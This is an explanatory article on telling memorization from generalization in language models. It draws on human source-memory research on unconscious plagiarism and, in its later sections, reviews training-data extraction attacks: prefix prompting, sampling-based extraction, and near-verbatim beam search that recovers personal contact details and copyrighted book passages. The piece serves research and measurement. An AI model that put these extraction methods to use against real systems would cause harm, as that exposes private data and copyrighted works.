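# Telling generalization from copying in language models, with lessons from human source memory

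## What counts as copying and what counts as generalization in a language model?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. Sometimes its output matches a training document word for word. The model may have stored that document, which researchers call memorization, or the passage may have been predictable from patterns in many other documents, which they call generalization. Courts hearing copyright suits need to tell the two apart, and so does anyone who wants to know whether a model solved an exam question or had the answer in its training data.

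### How a model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens make roughly 25 words of English. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a model whose training data include many fairy tales. After "once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 95 percent and, if the data also included Poe's "The Raven", give "midnight" a small probability. Software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

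These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted step by step during training. A large model has billions of them. Each adjustment raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training documents. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if the correct token had probability 1, 1 bit if it had probability 1/2, and 2 bits if it had probability 1/4. The loss falls whether the weights capture a general pattern, such as how English verbs agree with their subjects, or store a specific text, such as one newspaper article.

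Experiments on memorization usually split a passage into a prefix, the opening that the model receives, and a suffix, the continuation on which researchers test it. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of its token probabilities:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | prefix, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The probability of a suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the suffix gets longer. If a model gives each token of a fifty-token suffix a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of about half a percent. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60 percent, and at 0.5, it is less than one in a trillion. So a model that regularly reproduces a long passage must give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1.

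A further procedure, called decoding, turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. A University of Washington lecture, *Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

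The decoding method affects whether copied text appears in a model's output. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a case in which greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a training passage's 50-token suffix. The true 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged, even though the true suffix as a whole was more probable than the generated one. Greedy decoding can also produce very improbable text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives a hypothetical output whose first token has a probability of 99 percent and whose other 49 tokens have 1 percent each. Greedy decoding would produce this text every time, yet its total probability is about one in 10⁹⁸. The probability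 of a passage is therefore often more informative than the greedy output.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and computer scientists now often use Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction happens when a user intentionally obtains such a copy. Regurgitation is broader and covers any output that contains such a copy, whatever the user intended.

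Memorization, so defined, is a property of the weights and is fixed when training ends. Extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody runs the model. Raising the temperature until the output is noise will stop all regurgitation without changing the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the situation to a jukebox that plays the selected record only half of the time, though the record is always in the machine. A failed extraction is thus weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text. They also require the probability of a copy to be high enough to rule out coincidence, because a program that emits random tokens has some chance of producing any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that chance is about one in 10²³⁵ for a given fifty-token passage.

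General patterns, as well as coincidence, can explain a match between a model's output and its training text, so the legal definition is too loose for determining what a model learned. For example, someone could "reconstruct" a multiplication table from a model that had never stored one. This matters little for Cooper and Grimmelmann's purposes, because they are mostly concerned with distinctive works such as newspaper articles, where broader patterns could not plausibly produce a long match. A narrower definition works better for measurement. Memorization is the information that a model's weights hold about a specific training text beyond what general patterns would let the model predict. Generalization is producing or predicting text, including text that never occurred in training, from patterns learned across many examples. Extraction is getting a model to reproduce a memorized training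 text in its output. Much of the literature defines memorization differently. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes exact reproduction of training sequences as a prominent definition, which doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the words.

A member is a text that was in the training data, exactly or as a near-duplicate, and a non-member is one that was not. Near-duplicates count because a model can learn a passage from imperfect copies of it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research on this "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from partly overlapping versions. A member is not necessarily memorized, since it may leave nothing in the weights beyond its contribution to general patterns. A model can also produce a non-member that it cannot have memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example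 of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an event that no training image shows.

A model's output can also come straight from the prompt. When Cooper and Grimmelmann told ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* after them, it did so. It did equally well with a parody about spices and a diner that they had written for the test. The monologue may well be in the weights, but this test could not show that. The parody made the test a small matched comparison, which runs the same test on training texts and on similar texts that the model cannot have encountered.

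### The same output from different causes

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use counting as their example. Many models can correctly count from 1 to 1000. That sequence may well appear in the training data, but a model does not need to have seen it, because the rule for getting from one number to the next is enough. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, similarly consider a training document that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model could produce that same answer either by recalling stored digits or by multiplying.

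A stranger's phone number is different because no rule can be used to work it out. If all ten digits are random, the chance of guessing them is one in ten billion, and a model that reproduces them must have obtained about 33 bits of information from somewhere. Real phone numbers have some structure, such as area codes, so general knowledge can supply a few of those bits. The rest must come from the prompt or the weights. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. GPT-type models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about a hundred million random phone numbers if it stored nothing else.

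Most text lies somewhere between the counting sequence and the phone number. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the case of a prompt reading "The murder was committed by". A model may well continue with "John Doe", and the full sentence may well be in the training data, but "John Doe" is a common placeholder name and would be a likely continuation anyway. They make the point with Bayes' rule:

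P(suffix | prefix) = P(suffix) × [P(prefix | suffix) / P(prefix)]

The term P(suffix) is the probability of the continuation across prefixes in general, which is high for "John Doe". The bracketed term measures how strongly this suffix is associated with this prefix. Tiwari and colleagues count a sequence as memorized only if both the bracketed term and the overall probability are large. They applied this test to training text of two model families, LLaMA and OPT, and found that it rejected between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that the older criterion would have labelled memorized.

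That is a large correction, but the counting example suggests that it may still be incomplete. The continuation "501, 502, 503" is rare after a random prefix and almost certain after "498, 499, 500", so the bracket is large and the test would classify the sequence as memorized. The test filters out common phrases but not text that a model derives from the prefix by a rule.

### How much each cause explains

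Ghosh and colleagues imagine a German speaker and a person who speaks only English learning the same German paragraph by heart, until both can recite it perfectly. The German speaker understands the words and grammar, and could have guessed many of the words from the preceding ones without having read the paragraph. The English speaker sees only a string of letters and has to store nearly all of it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the English speaker's recitation involves more memorization, even though the two recitations are identical.

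If that is right, the amount of memorization depends on what the person or model could have predicted without memorizing the text, so it cannot be determined from the text or the performance alone. The German speaker also knows the paragraph by heart, and may have stored every word of it, including the ones that were easy to guess. Because the measure counts only what storage adds to prediction, it can come out low even when a complete copy exists. That is a real drawback for a copyright lawyer who wants to know whether the copy exists, but it is the right measure of how much a model's performance depends on having trained on a given text.

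The two causes also mix within a single passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint a test in which a model received the opening of an encyclopedia entry on *Conus patae*, a sea snail. The model exactly reproduced the next two sentences, which warn that these snails are venomous and that people should handle live ones carefully or not at all. It then began a section headed "Description" where the original has "Distribution", so the usual exact-match test counts this as a failure to extract the text. The matching part is also hard to interpret, because the warning would suit an entry on any cone snail and the model could have learned it from similar entries. Whether to call such a stock formula a pattern or a stored text is partly a matter of convention. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it is also a "pattern" that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of one Douglas Adams novel,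 and that a model that learns enough such patterns has memorized the book. They treat memorization as one extreme on a continuum of ways to learn.

Whether a model copied a passage often has no yes-or-no answer, so it is more useful to ask how much of its performance comes from copying and how much from generalization. In an artificial language, we can estimate this by subtraction. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a made-up grammar, where the experimenters could calculate how well a perfect learner would do. Complete knowledge of the grammar saves 14.51 bits compared with a naive predictor. Suppose a trained model saves 18 bits on sequences from its training data. The grammar can account for at most 14.51 of them, so at least 3.49 bits must be information about which sequences occurred in training.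 If the model's savings on training and held-out sequences grow together, it is learning the grammar, while a widening gap points to memorization.

No one can write down everything that makes English text predictable, so for natural language the baseline has to be an estimate. Morris and colleagues use a larger model with much broader training data as a stand-in for the perfect learner, and measure memorization as the bits that the model under test saves beyond it. The larger model's training data included the smaller model's training texts, so anything the larger model had memorized about a passage would count as generalization, and the estimate of memorization would be too low.

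Researchers have three main kinds of evidence. They can give a model the prefix of a training text and see whether it reproduces the suffix. They can compare the model with one trained without the text, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization scores. Or they can inspect the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes for signs that reciting a stored text works differently from composing a new one.

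People have a related problem when they recall an idea without its source and mistake it for a new one. Psychologists call this error unconscious plagiarism and have studied it experimentally since 1989. They distinguish memory for an item from source memory, which is knowledge of where the item came from, and a person can have one without the other.

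## How do people come to present remembered ideas as their own?

Psychologists usually explain unconscious plagiarism with the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). According to the framework, people infer where a memory came from from its contents, rather than reading its origin from a label stored with it.

Suppose a woman remembers a suggestion that her office buy a second printer. She may remember a colleague's voice, which is perceptual detail, or the meeting room where she heard it, which is contextual detail. The content may also be a clue if the colleague is always complaining about printers. Or she may remember counting the people in the queue and arriving at the idea, which is a trace of her own thinking. She will credit her colleague if she remembers the voice, but if she has forgotten both the voice and the room,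 she may well take the idea for her own.

People make most of these judgements quickly and hardly notice doing so, but they can also check a memory deliberately. An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. A person might reject that memory after recalling that Frank was out of town at the time. People are more likely to check this way when a mistake would have serious consequences.

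In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed two decades of experiments and judged the framework the most plausible account of unconscious plagiarism. However, psychologists can use it to explain almost any error after the fact by attributing the error to a missing or misleading cue. The most useful tests are therefore those where the framework predicts an error in one task but not in another.

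### Brown and Murphy's experiment

In 1976 a US court ruled that George Harrison had infringed copyright by subconsciously reusing the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Such cases are hard to learn from because nobody can check what the songwriter remembered.

In 1989 the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied the problem in the laboratory, where they could record who had said what. Students in groups of four first took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of bird. In the recall-own task, each student then had to recall only the examples he or she had given. Finally, in the generate-new task, each student had to produce further examples that nobody in the group had given.

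The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. In the recall-own task, 75 percent of the participants gave at least one plagiarized answer, and in the generate-new task 70 percent did. Nearly all of these answers had come from other students, and people rarely repeated themselves. They plagiarized more in writing than in speech. The error was much less common per answer, at about 3 to 9 percent according to Preston and Wegner's *The Eureka Error* (2007). The two sets of figures are compatible, because a person who gives sixteen answers, each with a 7 percent chance of being someone else's, has a 69 percent chance of plagiarizing at least once.

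Some of these repetitions would have happened without any memory of the other students' answers. A person who needs another fruit may say "apple" because apples are common, much as a language model may produce the name "John Doe". Each task therefore needs its own chance baseline. In the recall-own task, the baseline is how often a student who forgot an answer and guessed a plausible one would happen to match another student's answer. In the generate-new task, it is how often a student thinking of birds would happen to name one that the group had already named. Brown and Murphy found plagiarism above chance in both tasks, and many later experiments replicated this, according to *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016).

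The generate-new baseline is hard to set, though. An outsider who never attended the session would name common birds freely, while participants try to avoid the ones they heard. So participants could repeat fewer birds than the outsider even if some of their repetitions came from memory.

The recall-own task had a different weakness. Brown and Murphy required students to give as many answers as they had originally given, so students who ran out may have written down answers they suspected were someone else's. Timothy Perfect and Louisa-Jayne Stark raised this objection in a 2008 review. In most of the later experiments described below, people could stop when they had nothing more to report.

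The tasks also detect different failures. A student who writes "heron" in the recall-own task may know that somebody in the group said it and be wrong only about who. A student who offers "heron" in the generate-new task has failed to recognize that anyone said it.

### What makes people plagiarize more

In 1991, Brown and Halliday found that plagiarism increased when they extended the delay to a week. In a similar experiment reported by Hollins and colleagues, pairs of students named members of eight categories, such as fruit and kitchen utensils. When the students tried to recall their own words, their partners' words made up 5.7 percent of their answers after a day and 13.4 percent after a week.

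A further experiment by the same group shows why. They asked students to write down everything that came to mind while trying to recall their own words, putting their own words in one column and the rest in another. Students tested after a day wrote down an average of about 35 of their partner's words and put 8 percent of them in the wrong column. Students tested after a week wrote down only about 29 but put 29 percent of them in the wrong column. As one would expect from the source-monitoring framework, the longer delay made students worse at rejecting their partner's words, rather than bringing more of those words to mind.

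How often people plagiarize also depends on the material. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" finding words in letter puzzles. People then tried to recall the words they had found themselves, and to find new ones. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. Part of the difference may be coincidence, because a puzzle contains a limited number of words and anyone who searches it again is likely to find the old ones.

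In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999), Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini varied three conditions that should affect how hard source monitoring is: how similar the partners were, whether people were distracted, and the setting in which they recalled the ideas. All three affected plagiarism. People plagiarized more from a partner of their own sex, and more when they recalled the ideas alone than when their partner was present. The effect of similarity makes sense if people rely on perceptual detail, since similar voices are easier to confuse.

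A later set of experiments, *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016), found a limit to the similarity effect. The magazine *The Psychologist* reported that when people had to recall only one person's ideas, they confused their own ideas with their partner's more if the partner was the same sex. The effect was absent when they recalled both people's ideas and sorted them into two lists, which forces people to consider the source of every idea. Marsh, Landau and Hicks similarly found in 1997 that people plagiarized less when they attended to where their ideas came from.

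Preston and Wegner showed that people can mistake physical effort for a sign that they thought of something themselves. They had 26 students take turns with a partner solving anagrams on a computer, which displayed each solution after four seconds. Sometimes the students also had to squeeze a handgrip. In a surprise memory test, they claimed to have solved 10.5 percent of their partner's anagrams when they had squeezed during the problem and let go as the solution appeared. With other patterns of squeezing, the rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Solving a problem feels like effort followed by relief, and the students apparently took that feeling as evidence that they had solved the anagram. In later experiments, a hard-to-read font had the same effect, and people plagiarized less when they attended to where the effort came from.

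Preston and Wegner argue that source monitoring cannot explain the handgrip result. If squeezing had merely distracted the students from the source, it should have done the most harm while the solution was on the screen, and it did not. This is a good argument against distraction but a weaker one against the source-monitoring framework as a whole. The framework counts traces of mental work among the cues people use to identify a source, and a misleading sense of effort looks like one of those cues.

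### Improving someone else's idea

Single words are a poor model of most real borrowing, because people repeat a word unchanged. *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism* (1965) describes unintended word-for-word plagiarism as rare. It cites Carl Jung's observation that people typically use different phrases to repeat the general course of a story, including some unimportant details. People also tend to work on an idea between hearing it and claiming it. *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) therefore added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure. After the group session, participants imagined some of the ideas, thought of improvements to others, and listened to still other ideas again.

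Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, give detailed figures for a later version. Groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each participant then wrote three improvements to each idea in one quarter of the set, to make it more useful in their own life. For another quarter, the improvements had to suit a person over 65. They only imagined and rated the ideas in the third quarter, and did not see the last quarter again. A week later, they did the recall-own and generate-new tasks.

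In the recall-own task, 15.6 percent of the answers drawn from the untouched ideas belonged to someone else. The figure was the same for imagined ideas, but it was 36.6 percent for ideas that participants had improved for themselves and 36.2 percent for those they had improved for an older person. A second experiment, about student life, produced the same pattern with higher rates throughout. In the generate-new task, improving an idea did not increase plagiarism in either experiment. In the first experiment, people repeated untouched ideas most often, 1.23 of them on average, compared with 0.73 or fewer from each of the other three groups.

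The framework explains this difference well. Improving an idea requires some of the same thinking as inventing one, so it leaves similar traces in memory. In the recall-own task, people use these traces to decide which ideas were theirs, and so they claim ideas they only improved. In the generate-new task, they only need to know whether an idea is old, and they can recognize that it is by remembering that they worked on it.

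A simpler theory does not easily explain these results. Marsh and Bower had proposed that people judge source by the strength of a memory alone. On average, people remember their own ideas most strongly, their partner's less strongly, and new ideas least. People then call an idea old if its strength passes a lower threshold and their own if it passes a higher one. Marsh and Landau found some support for this in 1995, when they timed how quickly people recognized strings of letters as words. People responded faster to words they later plagiarized, which suggests that those words were more available in memory. But imagining an idea raises correct recall about as much as improving it does. In Perfect and Stark's first experiment, people correctly recalled an average of 2.8 of their own ideas that they had imagined, 2.4 that they had improved and 1.4 that they had left untouched. If strength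 were the whole explanation, the imagined ideas should have produced as much recall-own plagiarism as the improved ones.

Perfect, Stark and their colleagues also tested several other explanations for the improvement effect:

- Improved ideas are richer in detail. But when participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved, they plagiarized them no more than untouched ideas.
- Improved ideas are better, and people may prefer to claim good ideas. To test this, the experimenters told participants that judges had rated the ideas, and assigned the ratings arbitrarily. The number of improvements affected plagiarism in the recall-own task, and the ratings did not. In the generate-new task, it was the other way round.
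- People may fit an idea to their own lives as they improve it, and later take the personal detail as a sign of authorship. The nearly equal rates for improvements made for oneself and for an older person count against this.

Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, found the same split with a partner who posed as an expert on one of two topics. The partner's supposed expertise affected plagiarism only in the generate-new task, and idea improvement affected it only in the recall-own task. The two tasks are therefore not interchangeable measures of a general tendency to plagiarize.

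### Theft or confusion?

Macrae and colleagues jokingly called unconscious plagiarism "kleptomnesia", which suggests that people take ideas because it flatters them. A 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly gives some reason to think so. When they asked people how much they had contributed to joint work, such as the housework in a marriage, the partners' claimed shares often added up to more than 100%.

Brown and Murphy's procedure cannot show whether plagiarism is self-serving, because participants try to recall only their own ideas, so the only source error they can make is to claim somebody else's. Hollins and colleagues added a recall-partner task, in which people try to recall only their partner's ideas and can wrongly include their own. The table gives the share of all answers that came from the wrong person.

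| Experiment | Delay | Partner's words when recalling own | Own words when recalling partner's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words beginning with given letters | 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Members of categories | 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| | 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% |
| Same, with both people's words sorted into columns | 1 day | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| | 1 week | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| Same, writing down everything that came to mind | 1 day | 5.2% | 12.7% |
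| | 1 week | 16.0% | 23.7% |

In every row, people credited their own words to their partner at a higher rate than they claimed their partner's words as their own. They remember more of their own words, so when they try to recall their partner's, they have more wrong answers available and fewer right ones. The higher rate is therefore not evidence of generosity. Hollins and colleagues corrected for this by measuring what share of the recalled words from each person was credited to the wrong person. In the experiment with sorted columns, that share was 6.3 percent for people's own words and 9.4 percent for their partner's after a day, and 17.2 and 22.1 percent after a week.

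The corrected figures show slightly more theft, though the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small self-serving bias, but it makes a large one unlikely. Hollins and colleagues conclude that plagiarism is one case of a general difficulty in recalling things by source.

After a day, words that neither member of the pair had said made up 3.0 percent of the answers when people recalled their own words and 15.6 percent when they recalled their partner's. People seem to reason that if they cannot remember producing a word, the other person must have. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. If people were guided by vanity, they would tend to claim these words as their own instead.

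Marsh, Landau and Hicks found the same tendency when they showed people a list of old and new ideas and asked where each had come from. In all their experiments, people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's ideas. But each member of a group produces only a minority of its ideas, so "someone else" is a sensible guess when unsure. When people had produced a larger share, they claimed more of other people's ideas and credited fewer of their own to others. Hollins and colleagues used pairs to remove this imbalance in shares.

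Confusion also explains the results of the experiments on improvement better than vanity does. People who wanted credit would gain most by claiming the best ideas, yet the judges' supposed ratings made no difference in the recall-own task. The effect of improvement also persisted when experimenters paid people to avoid plagiarism. But these experiments cannot show how people behave when they care about the credit. Participants gain little from having thought of the word "bean" or listed a kitchen utensil, while people in a dispute over a song or a scientific discovery may well have motives that these tasks don't create.

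### How certain people feel

Reporting only the ideas they feel sure about may not keep people from plagiarizing. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, asked people to rate their certainty about each answer, without requiring a fixed number of answers. On average, people were less confident in plagiarized answers than in correct ones, but they still gave high ratings to a large proportion of the plagiarized ones.

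In a second experiment, participants reported what they remembered about the moment they had supposedly come up with each answer. They remembered more detail for correct answers, but they also confidently remembered at least one detail for a considerable number of plagiarized ones. An honest and careful person can therefore remember coming up with an idea that was someone else's, and asking how sure they are will catch only some of these errors.

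### Ideas developed with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, studied what happens when the partner is an AI system. They had 184 people propose five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants had to paste in a chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting parts. A week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and whether they had used it for the wording.

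| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves (second row), they were right about whose idea it was less than half the time. They usually claimed it as their own. This resembles the improvement effect, since writing a sentence about someone else's idea also leaves traces of one's own thinking.

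Another possible explanation is that participants judged an idea's source by the style of the sentence. At the test, they saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58 percent said that writing style had sometimes helped them to decide. If a participant recognizes her own style and assumes that the idea has the same source as the sentence, she'll be right when one source produced both but wrong about the idea when the sources differed. That would also produce low accuracy in the two mixed rows. A statistical model that separates memory from guessing suggests that people remembered the source of only 39 percent of the ideas they recognized, against 62 percent of the sentences, but it doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the errors in the mixed rows.

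The errors went in both directions here too. When the chatbot had helped with the sentence, people credited it with 36 percent of the ideas they had produced alone. Nobody in the experiment worked with a human partner, so we cannot tell from the results whether a chatbot causes more confusion than a colleague would.

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had worked entirely alone, they identified the source of an idea with 92 percent accuracy, and their average confidence was 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, their accuracy was only 38 percent, but their average confidence was still 80. In that condition, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answer was correct.

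## How much training text can be extracted from language models?

Brown and Murphy could count plagiarized answers because they had recorded what every student said. Researchers can check a language model for copying the same way if they have its training data, or a good guess at its contents. They prompt the model, compare its output with the training texts, and count the matches. Computer scientists call this an extraction attack because they first used it to find out whether outsiders could get private information out of a model.

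### The first attacks

Around 2020, many researchers thought that large language models copied very little. A model that had memorized its training texts should predict them much better than new ones, and large models did not. The loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 was only about 10 percent lower on its training texts than on other texts.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found many exceptions to this average. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and ranked them by several measures of how likely each was to be a copy. The best measures picked out passages that GPT-2 predicted far better than a cruder method did, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or a file-compression program. A compression program also does well on text that is trivially easy to predict, such as one phrase repeated over and over, so the comparison filters such text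 out.

The team picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. They confirmed 604 as memorized. Many were news headlines, error logs or software licences, but 32 contained contact details for people or businesses. Some strings occurred in only one training document, though usually many times within it. In a test on web addresses listed in one such document, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest model reproduced none of the addresses.

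The amount of text extracted also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi. With "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 digits right. A test using only the first prompt would have missed most of the digits GPT-2 had stored.

### The standard test

The GPT-2 attack could find only what the model happened to produce. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, started from the training data instead. They studied the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, a collection of 825 gigabytes of text called The Pile, is public. Most later studies use a version of their test:

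1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as a prompt.
3. Generate 50 more tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted if all 50 generated tokens match the true suffix.

Researchers call this discoverable extraction. Only people who already have the text can run the test, because it requires the true prefix.

Carlini and colleagues found that the extraction rate rose with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the training data, and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33 percent of the test passages after a 50-token prefix and 65 percent after a 450-token prefix.

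A larger model might score higher only because it is better at predicting English. To check this, the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. General patterns could therefore account for a small part of GPT-Neo's score, and most of the rest depended on training on The Pile.

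Because repetition makes copying more likely, one remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Carlini and colleagues found that, among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, a model trained on the full data reproduced 3.6 percent, while a model trained on data with duplicates removed reproduced 1.2 percent. Removing duplicates did not help with passages that occurred more than about a hundred times, probably because the software misses some near-duplicates.

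The standard test suggested that models had memorized around 1 percent of their training data, but the attack on GPT-2, carried out without access to the training data, had turned up only a few hundred passages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, repeated the older kind of attack on nine models with public training data. They prompted the models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and checked whether any 50-token stretch of the output appeared anywhere in the training set. Between 0.16 and 1.4 percent of the generated tokens were part of such a match, and each model produced hundreds of thousands to millions of different copied strings in a billion tokens of output. The older attacks had mostly worked, but nobody had been able to check more than a few of the outputs.

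### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding can miss a suffix that the model would often produce under sampling, so *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* proposed scoring the probability of the exact suffix instead. This takes no more computation than the standard test, because running the model once on the true passage gives all the token probabilities.

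The result, p, also shows how many attempts an extraction would take. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, the chance of producing the suffix at least once is 63 percent after 100 tries and 95 percent after 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In the case described earlier, where greedy decoding went wrong at the 37th token, the true suffix had a probability of 16.2 percent. Sampling from that model would take about six tries on average to produce the suffix, and 17 tries would give a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once.

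Researchers must decide how large p has to be before they count a passage as extracted. Many now use 0.1 percent, which gives a 95 percent chance of producing the passage at least once in about 3,000 tries. Even at this threshold, a 50-token suffix counts only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87 percent (a geometric mean). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets the threshold from the probabilities of similar texts outside the models' training data. A company worried about leaks might choose a different threshold. An attacker who can check whether a credit card number works can make many wrong guesses and still find a real one, while someone looking for a passage of a novel without a copy of the book can't tell which of 3,000 outputs is correct.

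### Counting near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test misses a copy that differs from the original by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a suffix as near-verbatim if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements would turn it into the original.

Their example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3 percent, one slightly different version with a probability of 14.8 percent, and another with 6.7 percent. A single try can produce only one of these, so the chance of getting any of the three is the sum, 35.8 percent. Including the other close variants they found raises the total to at least 71.6 percent, five times the probability of the exact suffix alone.

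Checking every variant is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Generating outputs and counting the near-matches also takes a lot of compute, because measuring a probability of 0.1 percent reliably requires about 100,000 outputs per passage.

Cooper and colleagues use a constrained form of beam search, a procedure that follows several partial continuations at once. At each step, the search extends each partial continuation with each of the 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it keeps all the candidates, up to 800. It then discards those that differ from the true suffix by more than five changes and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of close variants, since the search may have dropped some of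 them. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

The method works because a probable continuation must consist mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. Any other token has a probability of at most 1/2, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability down to at most 1/1,024, which is below the 0.1 percent threshold. A continuation above the threshold can therefore contain at most nine such tokens among its 50, and the search covers exactly the continuations within this limit.

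The team tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from its training data. The extraction rate depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest, for the same model and passages. The looser criterion could have counted text that the model was merely good at guessing, but the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained.

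Allowing small changes added 1,606 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 70B. For 80 percent of them, the exact suffix could not appear, because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that the sampling method allowed at each step. Some differences were trivial, as in one passage where the likely output differed from the book only by a space after a dash.

### Whole books from open-weight models

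Copyright suits are about particular works, so lawyers need to know how much of a given book a model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports measurements for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the other half to include well-known titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

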